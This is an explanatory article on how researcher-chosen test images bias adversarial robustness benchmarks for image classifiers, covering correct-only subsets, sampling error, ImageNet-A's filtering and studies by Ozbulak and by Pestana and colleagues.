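# Selection Bias from Researcher-Chosen Examples in Adversarial Robustness Benchmarks

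## What does an adversarial robustness benchmark measure, and where are its examples chosen?

An adversarial robustness benchmark is a set of test images and scoring rules that measures how often an image classifier still gives the right answer when someone has altered or picked the images to cause mistakes. The result is usually one or two percentages per model, which readers use to rank models. These percentages depend on the classifier, the attack, and the images in the benchmark. Researchers usually select these images, for example by keeping only those that certain models get right, those that a certain model gets wrong, or a small part of a large dataset. Any of these choices can change a model's score even if the model stays the same.

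### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list of classes. In the usual procedure, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the network computes a probability for every class and returns the class with the highest probability. Two datasets are common in this field, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds photographs 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes. ImageNet is much larger, with 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes (*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2025). Researchers commonly use ImageNet's validation images as the test set.

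An adversarial example in the original sense begins with an unaltered image, the source image. An attack is an algorithm that searches for a small change, or perturbation, that makes the classifier return a wrong label although a person would still see the same object. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of the same name, state the condition formally. Let x be the source image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation and f_c the classifier's score for class c. The attack succeeds if

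argmax_c f_c(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is the size limit that the benchmark sets. Most work measures the size in one of two ways, as Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, observe. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench allows an L-infinity change of 8/255, so no colour value may move by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For ImageNet the limit is 4/255.

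A natural adversarial example is an unaltered photograph that researchers chose because a model misclassifies it. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 of them in a test set called ImageNet-A. All of the added difficulty comes from the choice of images, so selection is itself the test method in this kind of benchmark.

### Accuracy, attack success and transfer

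Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly before any attack. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that it still labels correctly under attack, so an image it got wrong from the start counts as a failure. An image should count as robust only if no perturbation within the limit changes its label. Nobody can check that exactly for large networks, so researchers run attacks and report the share of images still labeled correctly. That share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower it.

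The usual tool is AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks in which each attack tries only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as standard, and RobustBench as the reference benchmark. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack and re-tested published defences. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and in 13 of 49 cases the gap was above 10%. Most of this probably reflects weak attacks in the original papers, but Croce and Hein add that some of those papers had computed their figures on a subset of the test set, so part of the gap could come from the difference in images.

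Attack success rate is the share of initially correct images whose classification an attack makes wrong. It leaves out images that the classifier already misses, for a reason that Carlini and Wagner give in passing: if a classifier is right 80% of the time, the easiest attack needs no change at all on the other 20% of images. Counting those would credit the attack with the classifier's own errors. When both figures come from the same test images, they are tied together:

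robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

A small ImageNet model on the RobustBench leaderboard has 52.92% clean accuracy and 25.31% robust accuracy, which implies an attack success rate of about 52%. A stronger CIFAR-10 model has 89.48% clean accuracy and 62.82% robust accuracy, which implies a rate of about 30%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) has a checklist under which researchers should also report clean accuracy, which readers need to convert between robust accuracy and attack success rate.

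Robust accuracy is computed on the same list of images for every model, but attack success rate is computed only on the images that the attacked model classified correctly. Those images can differ from model to model even when the starting list is the same. This is current practice. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), for example, compute attack success on the "clean-correct population" in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* An attack may therefore look more successful on one classifier partly because that classifier's correctly classified images include more borderline cases.

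An adversarial example transfers when researchers made or chose it with one model and it also fools another. Transfer matters to attackers who have no access to the target model and must develop attacks on a substitute. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) puts the share of adversarial examples that transfer anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the dataset. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) counts a transfer only if both models classified the source image correctly.

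### From image pool to published score

Suppose a team builds a benchmark to compare three classifiers and says its scores measure robustness on everyday photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. The team starts with a pool of 50,000 labelled photographs, 50 of each kind. It makes choices at four points between this pool and the published score.

The team must decide which classes to keep. It drops rare classes and classes that people confuse, which leaves 200 classes and 10,000 photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues made the same cut for ImageNet-A, from 1,000 classes to 200, so that any remaining error would be glaring. In their example, mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier is less revealing about a classifier than mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. Such a cut probably makes a classifier look more robust, because it removes many of the similar classes that a small perturbation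 could push an image into.

The team runs its three classifiers on the 10,000 photographs and keeps the 5,000 that all three label correctly. This correct-only subset lets the team attack every classifier on the same images. Ozbulak and colleagues did this with seven models on the ImageNet validation set and kept 19,025 images, about 38% of the total.

Benchmark creators can also make the same choice without stating it. For a 2017 competition at the machine-learning conference then called NIPS, Kurakin and colleagues collected new photographs, let an existing ImageNet classifier label them, and had people verify the labels. If the organisers discarded the photographs that failed this check, as their account suggests, the classifier had labelled every remaining image correctly.

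For a companion set of natural adversarial examples, the team does the opposite and keeps only images that a model gets wrong. It runs a fourth classifier, the filter model, on the 10,000 photographs and removes every one that this model labels correctly, a step known as adversarial filtering. The filter model labels 85% of the photographs correctly, so 1,500 remain, and its accuracy on those is zero by construction.

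Last, the team decides how many images to keep. Attacking all 5,000 images of the correct-only subset would take too long, so it draws 1,000 at random. Sample sizes vary in real studies. Croce and Hein used 1,000 ImageNet images, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images per model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a fixed random quarter of the CIFAR test images. A random draw favours no model, but picking images by hand or taking the first ones in a folder might.

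The team now attacks its 1,000 images. Model A, one of the three classifiers, still labels 610 of them correctly, so the team publishes a robust accuracy of 61% for it.

### Selection bias, sampling error and leakage

Selection bias is the difference between a model's score on the chosen examples and its score on the population that the benchmark is supposed to represent. If someone had attacked model A on the whole pool, we would know its population score.

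| Images | Number | Right before attack | Right under attack | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool, 1,000 classes | 50,000 | 37,500 | 15,500 | 31% | 59% |
| The 200 chosen classes | 10,000 | 8,000 | 3,900 | 39% | 51% |
| Correct-only subset | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 60% | 40% |

The announced population is the whole pool, on which model A's robust accuracy is 31%. The choice of classes adds 8 percentage points and the correct-only rule adds another 21, for a total selection bias of 29 points. The correct-only rule removes 2,000 photographs that model A got wrong before any attack, which robust accuracy would have counted as failures. It also removes 3,000 that model A got right but another classifier missed. Model A still classifies only 900 of those 3,000 (30%) correctly under attack, compared with 60% of the images that remain. Switching to attack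 success rate, which ignores initial errors, therefore reduces the distortion but does not eliminate it, since the correct-only rule still lowers that rate from 51% to 40%.

The size of the bias depends on what the score is taken to measure. If the team had reported a score only for photographs from 200 classes that three named classifiers all label correctly, 60% would be correct and unbiased. Similarly, a low score on ImageNet-A accurately measures performance on ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks and colleagues present as far harder than the ordinary test set. The score becomes biased when a reader takes it as an estimate of performance on ordinary photographs.

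Descriptions of a benchmark's images can also change after publication. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) notes that a set of 1,000 images from the 2017 competition is still in wide use. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes these images as part of the 2012 ImageNet dataset, but the competition's organisers wrote that they had collected images never used in a public dataset. Under each description, the same score would apply to a different population of images.

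Random sampling error is the part of a result that depends on which images were drawn by chance. Model A reaches 60% over the full correct-only subset and 61% on the 1,000 images the team drew. If p is the share over all eligible images and n is the number drawn, the typical error is about √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.5 percentage points here. Drawing four times as many images halves it. If the team had attacked all 5,000 images, this error would have disappeared, but the 29 points of selection bias would have remained.

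Ozbulak and colleagues drew 1,000 images from their 19,025 candidates and repeated this 10,000 times. Single draws gave different results because of sampling error, but their average closely matched the result for all candidates. All the draws came from the same 38% of the validation set, so repeating them could not show how the excluded 62% would have behaved.

Leakage means that a model's training data included test images, or near copies of them, so the model can answer partly from memory. It normally raises scores, and only for the models that had the exposure. Selection bias can raise or lower a model's score even if the model never saw the test images. It also needs a different remedy. Kurakin and colleagues guarded against overfitting to known images by collecting new photographs and keeping a final set of 5,000 secret until the evaluation, but neither measure would undo the effect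 of letting a classifier help decide which photographs entered the set. The term "adversarial benchmark contamination" can be confusing because it refers to the bias from examples chosen or made to be hard, not to leakage.

### Why researchers select

The most obvious reason to test on only some of the available images is computing time. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, generating a single adversarial example takes dozens of forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one forward pass for ordinary classification. The appendices of *RobustBench* (2020) list run times of up to 15.1 hours for a single CIFAR-10 model on one graphics processor. Robust models take longest because AutoAttack stops working on an image once an attack succeeds. The maintainers considered it infeasible to use all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, so they drew 5,000 at random and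 published the identifiers so that everyone could use the same images. Drawing at random adds sampling error but no selection bias.

Easy test sets also make models hard to tell apart. Hendrycks and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe ImageNet test images as mostly simple, clear close-ups, and report that ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on typical photographs of the 200 ImageNet-A classes. Suppose two models score 94% and 95% on 1,000 images. The gap is ten images, or one percentage point, and the sampling error of either score is about 0.7 points. Removing the images that every model classifies correctly leaves the ones on which models differ, but the score then no longer describes performance on typical photographs.

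Finally, some failures are too rare to collect by chance. To find dragonfly pictures for ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs, and their filter left 8,925. A random sample of 100 dragonfly photographs would have held about eleven such cases, before any check that the pictures were clear and showed only one kind of object. The ordinary ImageNet test set was too small to be the only source, because some classes would have had no images left after the first round of filtering.

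## How much does the result of an attack depend on which images are attacked?

When researchers draw 1,000 test images at random, an attack's measured success rate typically differs by about two percentage points from one draw to the next. If they pick the images by some other rule, the difference can be far larger. In one experiment described below, adversarial examples made on one model fooled a second model for 2% of the images in one group and 88% of those in another, with the same attack and the same two models. Most published results lie between these cases, because researchers usually draw at random from a pool already filtered using some set of models.

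### The correct-only subset

The usual filter is the correct-only rule. It keeps a target model's errors on the original images from counting as successful transfers and gives every model the same images.

However, with the filter, a model's initial errors no longer lower its score. Suppose two new models, A and B, are tested on the same 1,000 images. Model A has 90% clean accuracy and a 40% attack success rate, so it starts with 900 right answers and loses 360, which leaves 540 and a robust accuracy of 54%. Model B has 70% clean accuracy and a 30% attack success rate, so it starts with 700 and loses 210, which leaves 490 and a robust accuracy of 49%. Model A has the higher robust accuracy even though its attack success rate is worse. Someone choosing a classifier would probably prefer A, which gives 50 more right answers under attack and 200 more without one.

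Testing both models only on images that both get right can give a third result. Suppose A gets right all 700 images that B gets right, plus 200 more, and the attack breaks 150 of those 200. Those 200 images are likely to be harder, with A's answers on them less secure. The attack then breaks 210 of the 700 shared images for each model, so the two tie.

The team adds an older, weaker model C, which classifies only 500 of the 700 images correctly. Suppose the attack had succeeded against A on 100 of the 200 removed images and against B on 90.

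| Images attacked | A: attacked | A: broken | A: success rate | B: attacked | B: broken | B: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own correct images | 900 | 360 | 40% | 700 | 210 | 30% |
| Correct for A and B | 700 | 210 | 30% | 700 | 210 | 30% |
| Correct for A, B and C | 500 | 110 | 22% | 500 | 120 | 24% |

Model A now looks slightly better than B, and both look more robust than before, although neither has changed and C's performance may not matter to anyone. A correct-only subset can't be larger than the set of images that its weakest model classifies correctly. Adding a weak model therefore limits the test to images that this model can classify, which tend to be easy for the other models too.

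### Seven models and 19,025 images

Ozbulak and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of this question. They noted that most ImageNet attack studies use only some of the validation images, most often 1,000, and treat all correctly classified images as equally suitable to attack. To test that assumption, they attacked every image in a subset of correctly classified images and recorded each result.

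The study used seven models. AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. ViT-B and ViT-L are the base and large vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another. The models vary widely in ability. AlexNet dates from 2012, and SqueezeNet's designers aimed only to match its accuracy with a fiftieth of the parameters, while the transformers were among the best ImageNet models when the study appeared. All seven models had to classify each of the 19,025 images correctly, so even the results for transfer between the two transformers cover only images that AlexNet can classify. The transfer rate between them would probably have been higher if the study had included all the images that both transformers classify correctly.

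The study used three attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes every pixel value by a small step that moves the model towards a chosen wrong class, cuts the total change back to the allowed limit, and repeats. The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) is similar but carries over part of the direction from earlier steps. The Carlini and Wagner attack (CW) searches for a small L2 change that makes the model score the wrong class above every other class by a set margin. PGD and MI-FGSM ran for 50 steps. If an attack failed with one randomly chosen wrong class, the researchers tried another, up to five times.

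At each step they also checked whether the altered image fooled any of the other six models, and kept the version with the smallest change. Any wrong label counted as a transfer. Checking at every step gives the attack many chances against each target, so a test that tried only the final image would probably find fewer transfers.

Seven models make 42 ordered pairs of source and target, so 19,025 images allow 799,050 possible transfers per attack. PGD produced 173,542 adversarial examples that transferred, CW 115,688 and MI-FGSM 535,775. If each example represents one image and one pair, the transfer rates are about 22% for PGD, 14% for CW and 67% for MI-FGSM.

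Some images transferred much more often than others. On average across the three attacks, 585 images transferred in fewer than 5 of the 42 pairs, while 1,743 transferred in more than 25. Images that transferred more often tended to need smaller changes, but the correlation was mild.

Ozbulak and colleagues then looked for fragile images without using any attack. They added two kinds of random noise and also made the whole image lighter or darker by a fixed amount, which they call a change in contrast. For 9,615 of the 19,025 images, at least one of these alterations changed the prediction of at least one model. For the other 9,410, no alteration changed any model's prediction. The two groups are almost equal in size and come from the same dataset, but the researchers found completely different transfer results when they compared attacks on them. An image counted as fragile even if only AlexNet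 misclassified it, in just one of many attempts, yet this test still separated images that are easy to attack from images that are hard to attack.

For all of these figures, Ozbulak and colleagues let each colour value move by up to 38 steps out of 255, compared with 4 on the ImageNet leaderboard of *RobustBench*. Random noise of that size is plainly visible in many pictures, so it is less surprising that half of the images failed. The smallest PGD changes that transferred from ViT-B to ViT-L averaged about 15 steps (0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1), so many of these attacks would no longer transfer under a limit of 4 steps. The share of fragile images at that limit is probably much smaller than half, though the researchers did not measure it.

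### How much of the gap is chance?

In the study's best-known result, Ozbulak and colleagues drew 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 images each and reported that the lowest and highest draws differed by up to 12.5 percentage points in transfer, 1.01 in L2 size and 0.03 in L-infinity size. They concluded that even random sampling can produce conflicting results.

The 12.5-point gap comes from PGD examples made on ViT-B and tested on ViT-L, where results ranged from 38.7% to 51.2% across draws, with an average of 44.7%. The supplement also contains a wider gap of 13.6 points, for examples made on AlexNet and tested on SqueezeNet, where results ranged from 41.2% to 54.8%.

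A gap of this size sounds alarming, but sampling theory predicts almost exactly that. The earlier formula for sampling error needs only a correction for the size of the pool. If a share p of the N images in the pool transfer, the typical sampling error, or standard error, for a random draw of n images is

√(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1)).

The second factor is needed because a draw that includes a noticeable part of the pool tends to differ less from the pool. With p = 0.5, n = 1,000 and N = 19,025, the first factor is 1.58 percentage points and the second is 0.97, so the standard error is about 1.5 points.

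The lowest and highest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution lie on average about 7.7 standard errors apart, which here means about 12 points. The observed gap was 12.5 points. Repeating the 10,000 draws would shift the gap by more than half a point either way, so chance can account for nearly all of it.

Two papers rarely use the luckiest and the unluckiest of 10,000 draws of images. Two independent draws typically differ by √2 times the standard error, or about 2 points, and by less than about 4 points in 95% of cases. Conflicting results are possible, as Ozbulak and colleagues write, but only when the real difference between two methods is a few points or less.

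In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured the same models on three random sets of 5,000 ImageNet images. ResNet-50's clean accuracy was 75.9%, 74.8% and 76.3% on the three sets. Under a weak one-step attack with a limit of 0.01, its accuracy was 7.4%, 6.7% and 7.8%. The formula predicts differences of this size for samples of 5,000.

Using the same images for every method reduces the problem further. Suppose two attacks run on the same 1,000 images, and only the first succeeds on 60 of them while only the second succeeds on 40. The other images give the same result for both attacks, so they add no noise to the comparison. The first attack leads by 2 points, with a standard error of about 1 point. With a separate draw of images for each attack, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, and a 2-point lead would be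 little evidence that the first attack is stronger.

### Choosing images by difficulty

Results differ little between random draws because each draw contains a similar mix of easy and hard images. A selection rule that alters this mix can change the result much more, as another part of the same study shows.

Testing every image against every model takes a lot of computation, so Ozbulak and colleagues looked for a marker of fragility that is easier to compute. The best simple candidate was the ratio of a model's second-highest predicted probability to its highest. If a model gives 50% to the right class and 40% to the next one, the ratio is 0.8, and a small change could reverse their order. If it gives 95% and 1%, the ratio is about 0.01. For PGD, the ratio had a correlation of 0.58 with the number of successful transfers and −0.64 with the L2 size of the change needed. For MI-FGSM, the correlation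 with successful transfers was only 0.42. Even the 0.58 correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation between images, so the ratio is more informative about groups of images than about any single one.

The researchers sorted the 19,025 images by this ratio and repeated the random draws within the lowest tenth and the highest tenth. The average transfer rates with PGD are below.

| Made on → tested on | All images | Lowest tenth (hard to attack) | Highest tenth (fragile) |
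|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B → ViT-L | 44.7% | 27.5% | 72.8% |
| ViT-L → ViT-B | 67.2% | 52.6% | 86.0% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 29.4% | 7.4% | 69.2% |
| AlexNet → SqueezeNet | 47.8% | 5.6% | 94.0% |
| ViT-L → AlexNet | 34.2% | 1.7% | 88.2% |

The two groups are 45 points apart for transfer from ViT-B to ViT-L and 86 points apart for transfer from ViT-L to AlexNet. The 45-point gap is about 30 standard errors of a random draw of 1,000 images, so no plausible number of random draws would produce it. A rule that picked only the clearest photographs, or only those that a model classified with high confidence, would probably push a test's result towards the lower end, even if the researchers intended no bias and ran no attack before choosing the images.

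As a remedy, Ozbulak and colleagues proposed trimming the pool at both ends, and reported that this cut the gap between the lowest and highest draws from 12.5 to 7.6 points. According to the supplement, the 7.6 comes from removing a quarter of the images at each end, which leaves 9,511. Removing a tenth at each end gives 8.5 points. The matching figure for L2 size fell from 1.01 to 0.71, but that result comes from removing a tenth at each end, so the two reported improvements come from different trims.

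The reduction in the transfer gap is also hard to explain. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard error depends on the average rate and the size of the pool, not on how much the images differ in fragility. After the heavier trim, the average transfer rate was still 42%, so random draws of 1,000 should have a standard error of about 1.5 points and an extreme gap of about 11 points, far more than 7.6. Other gaps in the supplement also differ from what simple random sampling should give. With CW from ViT-L to AlexNet, the gap is 12.1 points instead of about 8, and with MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 it is 8.1 instead of about 11. The paper does not discuss these differences, so the claim that trimming stabilises transfer rates needs to be tested again. The claim that it stabilises perturbation sizes is easier to accept, because removing extreme values narrows the spread of a quantity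 that can take many values.

Trimming also changes the population. The 9,511 remaining images are 19% of the ImageNet validation set, and they exclude images that at least one of seven models got wrong, that were very easy for the models, or that were almost misclassified. Ozbulak and colleagues report that trimming slightly lowers the average transfer rate and increases the average perturbation. They think this suggests that the ratio is better at identifying fragile images than hard ones. A smaller gap between draws would make results on these images easier to reproduce, but it would not bring them closer to the result for all images. A team can reduce sampling error by attacking more images.

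### Images that resist attack

Pestana and colleagues suspected that some defences looked effective because their authors had tested them on images that are difficult to attack in the first place. To show how strong this effect could be, they built a dataset of such images.

The researchers searched Flickr by keyword and downloaded about a million recent photographs, 1,000 for each ImageNet class. They chose recent photographs to avoid overlap with the models' training data. DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 all gave the expected label for 434,337 of them, or 43%. This share is not comparable with the 38% that Ozbulak and colleagues kept, because a keyword search also returns pictures that do not show the object. The researchers then attacked the 434,337 correctly classified images with PGD at a limit of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. All three models still classified 15,554 of these images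 (3.6%) correctly.

They named the set ImageNet-R, with R for "robust". It is unrelated to the better-known ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 score almost 100% on these images at the limit of 0.01 because of how the researchers chose the images. Results for models not used to select the images are more informative. VGG-16 kept 54.1% accuracy under the same attack on a random set of 5,000 resistant images, compared with less than 1% on each of three random sets of ImageNet images. Three other such models, MobileNet, ShuffleNet and MnasNet, kept between 41% and 58% on the resistant images and 0% on a comparison set. Resistance to attack therefore carries over between models to a large extent, although only about half of the images that resisted attack on three models also resisted it on a fourth.

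These results also show that the choice of images can matter without the unusually large perturbation limit used by Ozbulak and colleagues. The limit here was lower than the 4/255 of the *RobustBench* leaderboard, yet an ordinary model's accuracy ranged from almost zero to more than half, depending on which images were attacked.

The researchers next tested two defences that clean an image before it reaches the classifier. The Barrage of Random Transformations (BaRT) applies a random selection from 25 operations such as blurring and compression. ResUpNet is a network meant to repair the image's brightness channel. The table gives accuracy under PGD at the highest limit they used, 0.04 (about 10/255).

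| Model and images | No defence | BaRT | ResUpNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, comparison images | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| VGG-16, resistant images | 11% | 20% | 60% |
| ResNet-50, comparison images | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| ResNet-50, resistant images | 18% | 35% | 79% |

ResUpNet looks almost useless on the comparison images but like a strong defence on the resistant ones. The attack was much stronger than the one used to pick the images, so the high scores do not simply follow from the selection rule. Pestana and colleagues call the resistant images "defense-friendly". They say that some papers, which they do not name, picked clean images by hand and reported defences with nearly 100% accuracy.

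Researchers who pick images by hand could end up with many resistant ones without measuring robustness, because resistant images have a recognisable look. Pestana and colleagues trained classifiers to tell resistant images from others before any attack. A fine-tuned ResNet-152 reached 88.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 75% using only texture measures from a greyscale version of each image. Images in which neighbouring pixels differ a lot were more likely to be fragile. A preference for clean pictures with smooth backgrounds could therefore make a defence look better than it is.

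Resistance was also very uneven across classes. The 15,554 images cover only 604 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Those classes have a mean of about 26 images each but a median of 7, so a few classes make up a large part of the set. Filtering for resistance therefore also changes the kinds of object in a test. The mix of classes affects scores on ordinary benchmarks too, on a smaller scale. In the CIFAR-10 results of *RobustBench*, robust accuracy varies widely between classes and drops markedly for deer under L-infinity attacks, so a test set with fewer deer would give higher scores.

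The two studies disagree about how to recognise resistant images with little computation. Ozbulak and colleagues recommend the ratio of the two highest probabilities. Pestana and colleagues found that the difference between the two highest raw scores, called logits, was not a reliable guide, because many fragile images had a larger difference than resistant ones. For a single model, however, both measures put the images in exactly the same order, because a classifier turns logits into probabilities with an exponential function. If the two highest logits are z₁ and z₂, the ratio of the probabilities is e^(z₂ − z₁).

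Both findings can be right. A correlation of about 0.6 allows many exceptions, so the marker can differ on average between two large groups of images and still fail on many single images. The choice of comparison images may also matter. Ozbulak and colleagues had removed every misclassified image, while the comparison images of Pestana and colleagues seem to have included some. When a model is confidently wrong about an image, the difference between the logits is large, but there is no robustness.

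Pestana and colleagues suggest measuring a dataset directly, for example by the share of its images on which a given attack fails to change a given model's answer. For ResNet-50 at a limit of 0.01, this share was 1.00 on the resistant images and about 0.03 on the comparison images. The score can reveal an unusual test set, but it depends on the model and the attack, and it requires the same heavy computation as the benchmark itself.

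### How current benchmarks choose their images

Benchmarks for defences now mostly avoid selecting images by difficulty. The *RobustBench* leaderboard does not exclude images that a model misclassifies before any attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), which tests new combinations of attacks, follows RobustBench's rules and uses all 10,000 test images for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and the fixed random set of 5,000 images for ImageNet.

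AutoAttack begins from random starting points, so its result can change from run to run. In the appendix of *RobustBench*, four runs on a small ImageNet model with 25.31% robust accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.010 points. The standard error from drawing 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images is about 0.58 points, nearly 60 times as large. A paper that reports only the variation between runs therefore makes its robust accuracy look far more certain than it is as an estimate for the whole validation set.

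Comparisons between models on the leaderboard are more precise than this because every model is tested on the same 5,000 images. The conditions still aren't perfectly equal, because models may resize or crop the images in their own way before classifying them, which the maintainers accept as part of a model's design. The maintainers also found that different versions of the same software changed clean accuracy by up to 0.16 percentage points, or 8 images out of 5,000, so they fixed which versions are used.

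A small lead of one attack over another deserves some caution even on a complete test set. For one widely used CIFAR-10 defence, *RobustBench* reports that the two strongest attacks differ by 0.03 percentage points, or three images out of 10,000. The benchmark's maintainers advise testing new attacks on several defences.

Some defences are too slow to evaluate on the full test set. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) uses an image-generating model to remove perturbations before classification, and each step of an attack on this defence can require 50 to 150 passes through a network. The researchers therefore used 512 random test images. To check this choice, they evaluated existing defences on the same images, and for most of them robust accuracy differed from the leaderboard by less than 1.5 percentage points. With 512 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard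 error of about 2.2 points, so the agreement is as good as a random sample should give. This supports using random subsets, but it does not justify ranking two defences from separate papers by a difference of one or two points.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the February 2026 review that compares more than a hundred transfer attacks, uses the fixed set of 1,000 images from the 2017 competition. The researchers make adversarial examples on ResNet-50, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and test them on seven other ordinary models and five defences. Using the same images for every attack makes the comparison fairer, but 1,000 images are too few to rank attacks with nearly equal success rates. Against VGG-16, two of the attacks succeed on 74.9% and 75.1% of the images, a difference of two images.

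The review's definition of attack success rate also reintroduces the problem of initial errors. The review defines an adversarial example as an altered image whose original the target model classified correctly, but its formula for the success rate counts every altered image that the target misclassifies, whether or not the target got the original right. The description of the experiments does not mention filtering out images that a target model already gets wrong. Without such a filter, the reported rate is 100% minus robust accuracy, so a less accurate target will look easier to attack.

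The results suggest that the choice of images matters for at least one defence, a model trained on adversarial examples. Five of the weaker attacks succeed on 36.5% to 54.6% of the images against VGG-16, but all five succeed on 39.7% to 40.5% against the defended model. This is most likely because the defended model misclassifies well over a third of the images even without an attack.

Suppose the target model misclassifies 380 of the 1,000 images before any attack, and that attacks never correct a wrong answer. The basic iterative attack, with a reported success rate of 39.7%, would then have broken only 17 of the 620 images the model had right, or about 3%. A much stronger attack called GRA, with a reported rate of 49.7%, would have broken 117, or about 19%. GRA's published rate is a quarter higher than the basic attack's, but its rate on those 620 images would be about seven times as high.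 Readers could make this correction if the benchmark published each target model's clean accuracy on the same 1,000 images.

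## How was ImageNet-A selected to fool ResNet-50, and how do other models score on it?

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A from photographs that two ResNet-50 classifiers got clearly wrong, so ResNet-50 scores close to zero on it. Most other models in their paper score between 1% and 28%, compared with the usual 90% or more on typical photographs of the same classes. These low scores are good evidence that image classifiers share many errors, but weaker evidence about which architectures are more robust, because a model can also score higher by making different errors from ResNet-50.

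### Choosing 200 classes

The researchers cut ImageNet's 1,000 classes to 200. They avoided near-identical dog breeds, rare classes (such as snow leopard), classes whose look had changed since 2012 (such as iPod), vague classes (such as spiral), and common backdrops (such as valley).

Limiting the ordinary ImageNet test to 200 classes makes it much easier. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports that ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76% on the full test. If it reaches 90% on the 200 classes, the choice of classes has cut its error rate by more than half before anyone filters the photographs.

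Most of the errors that ImageNet-A leaves out are probably confusions between similar classes. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) sorted the errors of 962 models by type, after giving credit for any object that was in the picture. Confusions between similar classes accounted for up to 88% of the remaining errors on living things and up to 50% of those on man-made objects. ImageNet-A hardly measures this kind of error, so being unusually good at telling dog breeds apart adds almost nothing to a model's score.

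A fair comparison between ImageNet-A accuracy and ordinary ImageNet accuracy also needs to use the same 200 classes for both, so Taori and colleagues restricted the ImageNet test set to those classes. Comparing a model's ImageNet-A score with its accuracy on all 1,000 classes would understate the drop.

### From 81,413 dragonfly photographs to 80

Hendrycks and colleagues collected photographs from sites including Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, where users upload and label pictures of wildlife. They then filtered the photographs with two ResNet-50 classifiers, both trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They fine-tuned one on the 200 chosen classes and ignored the second's outputs for the other 800.

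The researchers ran both classifiers on ten crops of every photograph, normally the four corners, the centre and the mirror images of these five. They removed a photograph if either classifier labelled any crop correctly, or if either gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Each photograph was therefore tested twenty times, so few that the classifiers almost got right stayed in the set.

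Next, the researchers limited each type of misclassification, such as Persian cats labelled as lynxes, to 15 photographs. Graduate students then picked clear pictures that showed only one class. For dragonflies, the paper reports how many photographs remained after each step.

| Step | Dragonfly photographs left | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 | |
| ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 | 11% |
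| Limit of 15 per confusion | 1,452 | 16% |
| Selection by hand | 80 | 6% |

Only about one photograph in 1,000 passed every step, and each step can distort the result differently. People who upload to iNaturalist photograph animals in the wild, so their pictures probably include more distant or half-hidden dragonflies than ImageNet does. They also mislabel some photographs, and the filter increases their share. If 1% of the 81,413 labels were wrong, or about 814, ResNet-50 would disagree with nearly all of them. Those photographs would pass the filter and make up about 9% of the 8,925 that remained.

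The ResNet-50 filter changes the benchmark's difficulty the most. It keeps both photographs that are hard for any classifier and photographs that are hard mainly for ResNet-50, with no way to tell them apart. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that it also removes photographs of intermediate difficulty.

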